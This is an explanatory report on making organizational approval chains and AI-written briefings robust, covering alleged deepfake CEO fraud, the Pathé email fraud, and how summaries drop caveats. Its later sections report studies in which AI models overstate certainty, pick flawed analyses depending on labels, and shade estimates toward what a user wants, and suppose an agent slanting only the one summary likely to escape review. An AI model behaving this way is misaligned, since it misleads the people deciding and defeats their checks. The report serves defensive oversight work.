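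Suppose an organization receives 1,000 proposals, ten of them bad, and that *m* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1. Adding a fourth approver would block about 42 more good proposals but stop, on average, only 0.06 more bad ones. That is roughly 740 good proposals rejected for each additional bad one stopped.

This could still be worthwhile if a single bad proposal would ruin the organization and many rejections only lead to a question and a resubmission. But the burden is heavy, and most of it gives no protection against a false input that all four approvers share.

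### Who should go last

When approvers can correct a proposal as well as accept or reject it, their order matters. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of economic research on AI agents, describes an ordering rule from a 2025 model by Zhong in which each participant may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. Each participant's score is the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and those with higher scores should go later.

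Suppose 20% of draft purchase orders contain an error. An AI reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong orders but introduces errors into 10% of the right ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives it a score of 9. A finance manager corrects 60% of the wrong orders and introduces errors into 2% of the right ones, for a score of 30.

In this example, the AI reviewer is better at finding errors and should go before the manager. In that order, 10% of the orders are wrong when they reach the manager, and 5.8% are wrong at the end. If the manager goes first, 9.6% are wrong when they reach the AI reviewer, but 10% are wrong at the end, because nobody is left to catch the errors that the AI reviewer introduces.

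More generally, let *a* be a participant's probability of correcting an error and *b* the probability of introducing one. Putting X before Y leaves fewer errors exactly when *a*ₓ·*b*ᵧ is less than *a*ᵧ·*b*ₓ, that is, when Y has the higher score. Hadfield and Koh expect people to go last given the current state of AI, but they don't consider this order inevitable. A more reliable AI system could reverse it.

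The rule is limited as a defense because it assumes that the right action is known and that mistakes happen in carrying it out. It doesn't account for a manipulator who chooses which errors to create. It also doesn't apply to a chain of simple vetoes, where *m*ⁿ is the same in any order. For those chains, an assessor should check what evidence the last approver sees and whether that person can still stop the action.

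### What double checks achieve in practice

Some of the best evidence on repeated checks comes from hospitals, where nurses often have to ask a colleague to double-check a child's medicine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

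Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some form of double check for over 93% of these, so a compliance report would have looked excellent. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Westbrook and colleagues call 3,296 of the checks "primed" because the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they expected.

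Where policy required double-checking, the researchers found no statistically significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the data fit a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

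This is roughly what the formula predicts when *c* is high. The hospital paid for a second person and got little benefit. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they would have worked better. More encouragingly, when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high as without a check. Perhaps they were more attentive during checks they had chosen to do, or perhaps the nurses who volunteered were more careful anyway.

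A second approver may also share the first one's interests. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora tested the rule that two people must approve an action. In a standard corruption game, pairs behaved corruptly more often than people deciding alone. The pairs' messages to each other suggested that arguments for making money crowded out arguments for sparing other people harm.

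A laboratory game is weak evidence about how accountants or officials, who would risk their careers, would behave. But it shows that requiring two people to agree doesn't automatically protect a decision. If they discuss it before either has recorded an opinion, one can persuade the other to agree, even without a bribe.

The rarity of bad proposals also makes them harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

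If invoice approvers behave similarly, a test in which half the invoices are bad will greatly underestimate *m*. Three independent approvers with *m* = 0.07 would miss about 0.03% of bad invoices, but with *m* = 0.3 they would miss 2.7%, nearly 80 times as many.

Reading an invoice is quite different from scanning an image, and researchers disagree about how much haste contributes to missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that people seldom missed rare targets if they could correct a response they had just given. Wolfe's group later found that people often missed some kinds of rare target even with that option. Letting approvers withdraw a signature within an hour or so seems an easy precaution, however much haste contributes.

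Wolfe's group also found that short practice sessions helped if they included many targets and feedback. A payments team, for example, could spend ten minutes a week checking a batch of past invoices, several of them known to be false.

### The $129 million indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men over a fraud that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment alleges that from July 2024 to February 2026 they used AI to imitate company executives and lawyers from large firms. No court has tested these allegations. Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that requests to extradite the three men were pending in November and that lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

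The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee would receive an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, someone would use AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller would refer the employee to an outside lawyer, played by another impostor, who would say where to send the money.

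The employee therefore heard about the deal from two people who seemed to know about it independently. If the allegations are true, both belonged to the same group, so the second conversation raised the employee's confidence without providing new evidence.

Checking might have falsely reassured an employee. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, according to *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026), an article by the business owner Markus Brinsa, who read the indictment. Brinsa points out that an employee who looked up the name would probably have found a real lawyer. That search would have used evidence from outside the scheme, but it could not have confirmed that the lawyer was the person on the phone.

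The demand for secrecy also kept other people's knowledge out of the decision. The first email to one target came with a nondisclosure agreement, which gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues who might have known, for example, that the chief executive was on a plane that afternoon.

That target was a large New York investment bank. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in October 2024 the impostors persuaded an employee to authorize a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment. About a month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same kind of approach.

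The New York bank had a better chain in one respect, because somebody who had not been on the calls could still stop the money after the employee's approval. Any defense that relies entirely on the targeted employee spotting the fake would have failed at both banks.

The comparison can't support much more than that. As Brinsa notes, the indictment does not explain why the New York back office stepped in. It might have called the chief executive, distrusted the receiving account or noticed an unusual amount. The published accounts also don't establish what happened inside the Rhode Island bank. The bank may have had no later check, or its reviewers may have looked at the same papers and found them in order.

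ABC News lists losses for six victims, totaling about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, so this is a realistic threat for the hospital group. Nobody has published a count of the companies that stopped such a payment, so it is impossible to say how often back offices succeed.

### Two doubtful managers at Pathé

Pathé, a French cinema company, lost €19.2 million to impostors through its Dutch subsidiary in March 2018. The impostors apparently needed nothing more advanced than email. The details became public because the subsidiary's finance director challenged his dismissal in an Amsterdam court, which published its ruling that November.

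On March 8 the subsidiary's managing director received an email that appeared to come from the head of the parent company. According to DutchNews' *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018), the sender asked for a confidential payment of €826,521 for a takeover in Dubai and promised to repay it the same month. The managing director forwarded the correspondence to the finance director and remarked that it was strange.

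*Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018) reports that both managers had doubts. The managing director asked whether the payment could go ahead without the supervisory board, and the impostor promised to deal with that. The next day, a document arrived with the names and signatures of the French chief executive and the family shareholders. When the managing director asked to discuss a second payment by telephone, the impostor refused. The finance director commented that he had never experienced such a process.

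They made the second payment anyway, sending €2,479,563 on March 13. The later payments were so large that the subsidiary had to draw on the parent company's cash pool. By March 27 it had sent €19,244,304. Head office then asked what the withdrawals were for, and the fraud came to light almost immediately.

The approval chain looked strong on an organization chart. It had two senior approvers, and the finance director had worked for years as an accountant at KPMG. The check failed even though both managers noticed something odd and told each other so. The only other person they consulted was the impostor, who answered each new doubt with another falsehood. Their agreement to continue was therefore little better than one person's judgment.

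The staff in Paris were no cleverer, but they had better evidence. They could see the withdrawals in the company's own records and had not taken part in the emails. But they didn't ask questions until after the last payment. About €15.9 million, or 83% of the loss, went out after the second payment. If Paris had asked a question before releasing the cash, it might have saved much of that money.

Outside investigators found no evidence that either manager took part in or knew about the fraud. The court ruled that Pathé should not have dismissed the finance director on the spot, even though he had ignored several warning signs. It still ended his employment from December 1, with his salary paid until then. Both managers lost their jobs for making the payments, but they might also reasonably have feared losing them if they had refused a genuine request from the head of the group.

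### What each defense changes

The two cases suggest four defenses, which work on different parts of the formula.

**Calling back on a known number** mainly lowers *c*, because it brings in a person the proposer doesn't control. At Pathé the impostor avoided the telephone, but the group in the 2026 indictment allegedly arranged the calls itself. A familiar voice on an incoming call is now poor evidence, and so is a familiar face, as a faked video meeting at the engineering company Arup showed. Calling back still works if the number comes from records that existed before the request and haven't been altered. It doesn't help if the real chief executive is dishonest or mistaken.

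**Confirming accounts from separate records** also lowers *c*. A clerk can compare an invoice's bank details with those on earlier payments and call if they differ. This works well for old suppliers, but new ones have no earlier payments, so the clerk needs a record from another source, such as a contract held by the legal department or an entry in head office's list of planned acquisitions. If someone at Pathé had asked Paris for that entry, they would probably have discovered that there was no takeover.

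In **blind second review**, the second approver records a conclusion before seeing the first approver's. This lowers *m* by preventing the priming that Westbrook and colleagues observed. It does little to reduce *c* if both approvers have the same forged documents, or if both are AI reviewers built on the same model.

Blind review also lets an organization estimate *m*. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same batch of purchases. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a miss rate of about 20%. The second caught 8 of the first's 12, which suggests a miss rate of about 33%. The batch probably contained about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors, of which the reviewers found 14. But this method can't count false inputs that fooled both reviewers, so it can't be used to estimate *c*.

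**Authority to hold a payment without penalty** lowers *m* by making approvers more likely to act on their doubts. If an approver has doubts about a fraction *d* of bad proposals and acts on a fraction *s* of those doubts, then *m* = 1 − *d*·*s*. Training people to recognize fakes raises *d*, but the approvers at Pathé failed to act on doubts they already had, which is a problem of low *s*.

The effect can be large. Suppose approvers doubt 90% of bad proposals but stop only half of the ones they doubt (*s* = 0.5). Then *m* is 0.55, and with *c* at 0.1 a chain of three lets through about 25% of bad proposals. If a protected right to hold payments raises *s* to 0.9, *m* falls to 0.19 and the chain lets through 10.6%. Lowering *c* matters most once approvers act on what they notice. If they are afraid to, organizations should address that fear first.

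Staff could also misuse a right to hold payments, for instance to punish a supplier or block a rival's project. A time limit helps. For example, an approver might be able to stop any payment for two working days, after which a named manager outside the chain must decide. The organization should also expect most holds to be unnecessary. If a hold costs $500 in delay, and one in 500 prevents the loss of $400,000, the average hold prevents $800 in losses. If the organization reprimands people for the other 499, they will soon stop placing holds, even when one is needed.

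### Rebuilding the hospital group's chain

Suppose each of the supply contract's three approvers has a miss rate of 0.2 and *c* is 0.1. The group could direct its effort in several ways.

| Change | Bad proposals that get through |
|---|---|
| None: three approvers read the comparison | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth approver who reads the comparison | 10.1% |
| Use blind reviews, halving *m* to 0.1 | 10.1% |
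| Add a check that uses outside evidence and misses 20% of problems | 2.1% |

The outside check does so much better because it works whether or not the comparison is false. It misses one bad proposal in five, so it cuts the original 10.7% failure rate to a fifth. If the group replaced one of the three readers with the outside check, the failure rate would still be only 2.7%. That chain is as long as the original, so it need not reject more good proposals.

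These figures assume that the outside check can detect whatever is wrong. A call to another hospital about late deliveries will not expose a forged sterility certificate. If the approvers divide the work with no overlap, each fact may get only one check, so the group has to make sure its checks cover the facts that matter most.

| Who | Evidence from outside the comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
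| Head of surgical services | Samples of the gowns and gloves, used in surgery | Quality |
| Finance manager | Original price sheets and past invoices | Cost |
| One committee member | Calls to two customers the bidder did not suggest | Reliability |
| Purchasing office | Confirmation from the body that issued the sterility certificate | Safety |

The head of surgical services should record an opinion of the samples before opening the comparison, because a note that one bidder's gowns are "slightly stiff" could influence that opinion. For the same reason, the committee member should write down what the two customers said before discussing it with anyone.

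Timing needs as much care as the choice of evidence. The purchasing office sends the letter ending the old contract, so it should also have the authority to hold it until the other three results arrive. The office only needs to confirm that each check has a date, a name and a source other than the AI agent, which doesn't require judging gowns or prices. The deliveries are already late and each week of waiting does harm, so the group should start the calls while the agent is still gathering bids.

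The group's payments need a shorter approval chain. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, one clerk calls the number already on file, and a second clerk releases the payment only after seeing a record of that call. An instruction from the chief executive should not override this rule. The chief executive should tell the clerks so in advance, which will make it easier for them to resist an impersonator.

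### Signs that a chain is failing

An assessor can look for trouble in the approval records before anything has gone wrong. The most useful signs are these:

- An approver accepts nearly everything. Someone who has approved 1,996 of the last 2,000 requests may be receiving excellent requests or may not be reading them.
- Reviews are too short for reading. A bid file of 40 pages, at 400 words a page, takes about an hour at 250 words a minute. An approval three minutes after the file arrived shows that the approver relied on something else, probably the summary.
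- Later approvers never disagree with the first one, or their approvals follow within minutes.
- Approvers' comments repeat phrases from the proposal or the AI agent's comparison.
- Nobody has held a payment in the past year, or senior managers overruled every hold.
- Urgent or confidential requests skip a step that ordinary requests have to pass.

None of these signs proves that anyone has distorted a decision. A high approval rate may mean that staff sort out problems informally before they submit a request. Short reviews are reasonable for a repeat order of gloves. The assessor should compare similar requests, and look most closely when a decision near the top of the priority list shows several signs together.

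Interviews can fill gaps in the records. The assessor can take one recent approval and ask each approver what they looked at beyond what the proposer sent them. If the surgeon mentions the samples and the finance manager mentions last year's invoices, the chain probably contains at least two real checks. If everyone mentions only the comparison, all the approvals rely on one AI agent's work.

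## Checking the summaries and briefings that decision-makers rely on

An AI agent's comparison of bids can mislead every reader even if every sentence is true. Much of the harm from summaries comes from what the writer leaves out and how firmly the writer states the rest. Summaries written by people had these problems long before AI systems wrote briefings, and the older research is still a good guide to where they occur.

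### How doubts disappear on the way up

James March and Herbert Simon described uncertainty absorption in their book *Organizations* (1958). Someone close to the facts draws a conclusion from the evidence, then passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can't redo the reasoning, so they mostly have to decide how far to trust the sender. The recipient then draws a further conclusion from the first and passes that on. After a few rounds, the organization treats the first person's judgment as a fact and builds plans and budgets on it.

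Suppose a purchasing officer in the hospital group looks into a possible new supplier of gowns.

| Who writes | What they write | Doubt they drop |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing officer | "The supplier delivered 96% of orders on time last year. The figure is its own, covers two small hospitals, and predates its move to a new warehouse." | None |
| AI agent, in the comparison | "By its own figures, the supplier delivered 96% of orders on time at two small hospitals." | The warehouse has changed |
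| Head of surgical services, in a memo | "The supplier reports delivering 96% of orders on time." | The figure covers only two small hospitals |
| Committee secretary, on the agenda | "Recommendation: switch to the more reliable supplier." | The supplier provided the figure itself |

The three retellings in the table turn a finding with three caveats into an unqualified recommendation, even though nobody lies and each version is a fairly ordinary shortening of the one before. The committee can't recover the caveats by reading its agenda more carefully.

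March and Simon also recognized this as a source of power, because the person who turns evidence into conclusions influences everyone who later relies on those conclusions. Organizations can't stop summarizing evidence, because a board wouldn't have time to read it all. The realistic aim is to preserve the doubts that could change the decision.

Losses multiply as reports pass through more levels. In a 1967 paper on the size of firms, the economist Oliver Williamson assumed that each level of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction of what the level above intends. His model concerned instructions going down, but the same arithmetic works for information going up. If each level passes on 80% of the relevant qualifications, about 33% remain after five levels (0.8⁵). Anthony Downs gave an example with larger losses in *Inside Bureaucracy*, published the same year. If officials at six successive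 levels each pass on half of what they receive, less than 2% reaches the top.

If each of the purchasing officer's three caveats has a 33% chance of surviving five levels, and they survive independently, all three get through less than 4% of the time and none gets through about 30% of the time. Real losses are less regular, because staff may preserve a caveat that protects them from blame and drop one that would annoy their boss.

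*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) applies similar reasoning to organizations that use AI. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the weakening or loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent between the analysis and the executive's approval. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", even though every person and AI system along the way may have done a competent job.

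Hill distinguishes this loss of conditions from shortening. Longer briefings are not much of a remedy, because a 90-page report can bury important conditions that would all fit in a one-page summary. Hill's theory, from September 2026, is so far untested. But an organization could run one of Hill's proposed tests itself by comparing successive drafts of a recommendation, marking where each condition disappears, and then asking the person who approved it what the conditions were.

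### A computer purchase and a false source

In the early cases, people did the filtering. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), by the sociologist Andrew Pettigrew, describes how a British company chose a large computer. Most of what the directors heard came through the head of management services, who stood between the board and both the technical staff and the computer manufacturers. He and his senior subordinates favored different manufacturers, and his position let him present his own choice favorably and pass on unfavorable information about the others. The board bought the computer he wanted.

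This is a single case, and the manager had other advantages, including the directors' trust. Pettigrew's account can't establish that a better-informed board would have chosen differently, or that another computer would have served the company better. But it does show that an information bottleneck can work with very little deception. The subordinates disagreed with their manager and worked for the same company as the directors, who could probably have learned of the dispute by talking to them for an hour.

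The stakes were much higher in the case of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany. In 2005 a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on why American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Almost all their evidence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came from Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred of them. The American analysts who relied on the reports had never interviewed him.

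Some American intelligence officers came to seriously doubt Curveball before the war. Their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. Officials gave the commission conflicting accounts of who had warned whom. The agencies also had a second source on the laboratories, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had called a fabricator in a May 2002 notice. But the agency had not withdrawn his reports, and his claims appeared in the main intelligence estimate in October 2002 and in Powell's speech.

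The agencies distributed reports efficiently, but officers shared many of their doubts in conversations and emails among a few colleagues. The analysts mostly believed what they wrote, so their failure was not in itself manipulation, but the defector admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story. CIA officers had not interviewed him until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reporting about two months later.

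### What AI models do to doubts

An AI system can now be in the same position as Pettigrew's manager. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that such a system can gain real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs. The first question is how well these systems summarize when nobody is trying to misuse them.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the scientific texts they summarized. It looked for three ways of broadening a result: applying it to a whole category of people, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. For example, one study found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective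 and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did much better. The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by expert writers at a medical newsletter, and the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. They didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, and a change of tense is often harmless, so these rates overstate how often a reader would form a false belief.

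Newer models are not clearly better. Most of the newer ones in that study did worse than the older ones. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the narrower question of whether a rewritten sentence keeps the certainty of the original. The largest models they tested changed the certainty of 46% to 70% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, and of 19% to 27% of radiology findings when paraphrasing them. Journalists' own versions, which are only loosely comparable, changed the certainty of about 24% of the scientific findings by the same measure. Larger models did better than smaller models from the same family on some tasks and no better on others.

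Most of the models made claims firmer more often than they made them weaker. Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output several times, much as a report is rewritten when it passes through the levels of an organization. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology findings firmer after one rewrite and 40% after five. If every rewrite had made 20% of the remaining findings firmer, 67% would have changed after five, so Williamson's kind of arithmetic would have overestimated the change here. One likely reason is that many of the sentences contained no explicit doubt for a rewrite to remove.

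*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models, all small or older ones, on turning hospital notes into handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Given simple instructions, the models left out about half or more of the findings. They preserved the original degree of doubt in less than half of the findings they kept, and turned about two in five into definite statements, so "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". A standard automatic score for similarity of meaning was around 82% in every condition, so a hospital that relied on that score would not have seen the problem.

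The most recent evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which tested six leading models of late 2026 by asking whether anyone had already studied research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and mostly described earlier work as having done nearly everything. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgments.

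In a related test on questions adapted from published papers, three of the models made 138 false claims that a paper nearly answered a question when it had addressed a quite different one. When Zyskind had them check the papers separately, they rejected 120 of those claims. The newest models therefore seem able to recognize many of their own overstatements without reliably avoiding them. An organization can run a separate check to catch such overstatements, but it shouldn't expect a model upgrade to make that check unnecessary. If someone has altered the agent, its check is no more trustworthy than its original claim.

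### When the request changes the conclusion

Agents increasingly analyze data as well as summarize it, which gives them more ways to reach a slanted result. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical numbers under different labels. In the medical test, the agents analyzed 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol, a Covid vaccine or "X". Yang had already found that all four agents thought alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

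The data contained a real harmful effect. An agent could find it by adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure, or hide it with a flawed analysis that also adjusted for medical visits and medicines recorded afterwards. One agent, GLM-5.2, reported harm in every run where the exposure was labelled alcohol, but in only 12% of runs where it was labelled the vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 settled on the flawed analysis in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs. In the vaccine runs, it also kept working longer after finding the right answer. Yang then built data with no real effect, in which the flawed analysis made the exposure look harmful. With these data, three of the four agents were more likely to stop at the flawed analysis when the label was alcohol.

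An agent can have good reason to weigh its prior beliefs, just as a careful doctor would want stronger evidence for a surprising result. But someone who asks what a set of records shows may not want the agent's general opinions mixed in, and the final report doesn't separate the two. Yang's tests used artificial data that made mistakes tempting, so ordinary tasks may produce smaller effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was largely consistent, which suggests better design can help. Clearer instructions narrowed the gap for GLM-5.2, but even the clearest raised its rate of reporting harm from the vaccine to only 46%.

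The person requesting an analysis can also bias it. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated prices from 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The mergers raised prices by about 4% on average. In some requests, the user asked the model to determine the effect, and in others, the user said they wanted to show that prices had not risen. When the user stated that goal, several of the strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reported a much smaller increase. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones whose estimates changed most.

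Allen and Peterson argue that a model trying to do what the user asked could present the user's case charitably but should leave the estimate alone. The larger problem for an organization is that the committee usually sees the estimate without the request. A department head who wants a particular supplier might only need to ask the agent to show why that supplier is best, without altering the agent or forging anything. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) found that, across 30 business scenarios, some models challenged a manager's flawed directives and others went along with them.

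### What a fact-check misses

A summary can mislead through selection, omission, framing or false precision. The usual fact-check tests whether the sources support each statement in the summary, so it misses much of this.

| Distortion | Example in a bid comparison | Would a fact-check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: choosing which facts or sources to include | The comparison covers three bidders, and a good fourth supplier never received an invitation | No |
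| Omission: dropping a condition attached to a fact | "96% on time", without saying that the bidder supplied the figure | Usually not, because the bid does give 96% |
| Framing: presenting true facts so that they favor one conclusion | The current supplier was "late 40 times", when it also delivered 460 orders on time | No |
| False precision: being more exact or certain than the evidence allows | "92.3% on time", based on 13 deliveries | Only if the checker looks behind the arithmetic |

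The last example is correct to one decimal place, since 12 of 13 is 92.3%. But a record that short is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 99%.

Some omissions make a statement false. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in AI output, treats dropped qualifiers as a separate type of error and gives the example of "may acquire" becoming "will acquire". A fact-checker should catch that. Omissions that leave the shortened sentence true are harder to catch, because the checker finds support for the sentence and looks no further.

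The way a briefing weights scores can also frame a decision. Suppose bidder A scores 9 out of 10 for price and 6 for reliability, and bidder B scores 6 and 8. If both factors count equally, A wins by 7.5 to 7. If price counts for 30% and reliability for 70%, B wins by 7.4 to 6.9. So even if every score is fair, whoever chooses the weights can determine the winner. B wins whenever price counts for less than 40%, and a committee that knows this can debate the weight openly.

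### Comparing the defenses

Decision-makers can protect themselves in four main ways, each better at finding some distortions than others. The ratings here are rough.

| Defense | Selection | Omission | Framing | False precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample of the originals | Only within the file | Good | Fair | Good |
| Commission rival briefs from separate sources | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
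| Require caveats to travel with conclusions | Poor | Good, if the writer admits them | Poor | Good |
| Speak directly to whoever knows the facts | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

Checking a summary against the original documents works best when the reader starts from the originals. People tend to start with the summary and look up its claims, which will never reveal a page the summary left out. The reader should also pick some pages of the originals at random, note anything that could affect the decision, and then see whether the summary mentions it. Neither check will reveal documents that were never added to the file.

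Rival briefs are better at finding omissions. Park cites the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argue that advocates supply selective information but competition keeps this in check, because the losing side can object. One brief might argue for the new supplier and another for keeping the old one. The writers must gather their evidence separately. Hill suggests that independent challenge should preserve more doubts than extra outputs built on the same premises. Two briefs that both relied on Curveball would have agreed. Two briefs from the same AI model may also reflect the same priorities. A second brief costs about as much as the first, though, and a reader given two one-sided documents may just pick the one they prefer.

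Requiring summaries to include caveats alongside conclusions takes much less effort, but asking an AI model to be careful is an unreliable way to achieve this. In Belem and colleagues' tests, adding three instructions, including one to preserve the level of certainty, reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralized summary. Findings on model settings also conflict. Making the models' wording less random reduced broad claims in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but increased distortion in Belem and colleagues' tests.

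A fixed template seems to work better. Zyskind built each answer from a template that began with the model's separate yes-or-no judgment and then listed what the closest paper left unanswered. With this template, GPT-6 Astra's rate of plain reporting rose from 8% to 95%. A briefing template could put each conclusion beside its source, its main doubt and the finding that would reverse it. Reviewers can then check whether the summary presents the source's tentative claims as certain. This is one of six questions about certainty in the checklist from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026). Writers may respond by adding a page of standard disclaimers, which hides the important doubt as effectively as leaving it out. Limiting each conclusion to three caveats, all specific to the decision, would discourage this.

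Talking directly to the person who has the information is the quickest way past a bottleneck. Downs recommended that senior officials sometimes bypass the intermediate levels, and Pettigrew's directors could have done so by inviting the technical staff to a meeting. The person with the information may also have a reason to mislead, as Curveball did, so direct access works best when the questioner has other evidence to compare with the answers. It can also fail if the person's boss is in the room.

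### How many summaries to check

An organization that produces thousands of summaries a year can't apply every defense to each one. Random checks can tell it whether distortion is common. If a fraction *p* of summaries is distorted and the organization checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 5% of summaries are distorted, checking 60 will turn up at least one distorted summary about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is distorted, that chance falls to about 6%, and raising it back to 95% would take roughly 3,000 checks. Finding nothing wrong in 60 summaries is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 5% are distorted, but almost no evidence that none are.

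The formula assumes that checkers recognize every distorted summary they check. If they notice only half, and 5% of summaries are distorted, the chance of catching at least one in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The organization then needs about 119 checks to get back to 95%. Checkers who only verify facts could miss considerably more than half.

A manipulator has no reason to spread distortions evenly. If an AI agent writes 1,000 summaries a year and slants only the one behind the largest contract, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. Reviewers therefore need to check every high-stakes summary, which often takes less time than random sampling. At half an hour each, 3,000 random checks would take 1,500 hours, while spending four hours on each of the 20 most important summaries would take 80.

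Random checks are still useful for routine work, where honest errors and crude biases appear often enough to find. Someone other than the agent should draw the sample after the agent has finished writing, so that the agent can't take more care over the summaries it knows will be checked. The same approach suits AI summaries of public comments.

### Checking the hospital group's comparison

The $2.4 million supply contract is at the top of the hospital group's list, so the three-page comparison of bidders needs a full check. The group already plans to get outside evidence on the leading bidder's gowns, prices, deliveries and sterility certificate, but that evidence will not show whether the comparison was fair to all the bidders.

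The purchasing office can start by checking which companies the agent selected, before the agent has written anything. It asks two other hospital groups which companies they considered for similar contracts and compares their answers with the agent's list of invitations. If a strong supplier is missing, inviting it at this stage adds a few days, while inviting it after the vote could mean starting again.

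One committee member then reads the bids before opening the comparison. Reading three 40-page bids takes a little over three hours at the reading speed used earlier for bid files. The member writes down the five points that seem most important in each bid and looks for them in the comparison. For every claim in the comparison that could change which company wins, they also find the page it came from and check whether the wording there is as firm.

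A rival brief would be useful here because the case for switching rests on the current supplier's record. The agent may report that the supplier was late 40 times in a year. A warehouse manager checking the delivery records might find that 30 of those late deliveries fell within six weeks after a fire at the supplier's depot, which has since reopened. The supplier may still be the worse choice, but the committee would know that it was late ten times in the other 46 weeks.

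The file should also include the agent's instructions. If the head of surgical services asked the agent to "show why we should switch", the purchasing office should have it redo the comparison from a neutral request and see whether the ranking or the figures change. The office can also ask the agent to calculate how far the weight given to price would have to fall before another bidder won.

The purchasing officer who made the original finding should attend the meeting for ten minutes, and the agenda should give the officer's caveats instead of the flat recommendation. It might read: "Switch supplier, provided that two customers we chose ourselves confirm its deliveries since the warehouse move. The 96% on-time figure is the supplier's own and covers two small hospitals." From those 29 words, the committee can learn what to find out before it votes.

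## Protecting committees and boards

The hospital group's purchasing committee could receive a fair comparison of bids, check it carefully and still choose one supplier although most members prefer another. Even if every member of a group judges sensibly, someone can manipulate its decision by controlling the order of votes, deciding which members learn what, or choosing whom to persuade first.

### Agenda control

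Suppose three members rank suppliers A, B and C as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer supplier A to supplier B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each supplier beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the committee has no majority favorite. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

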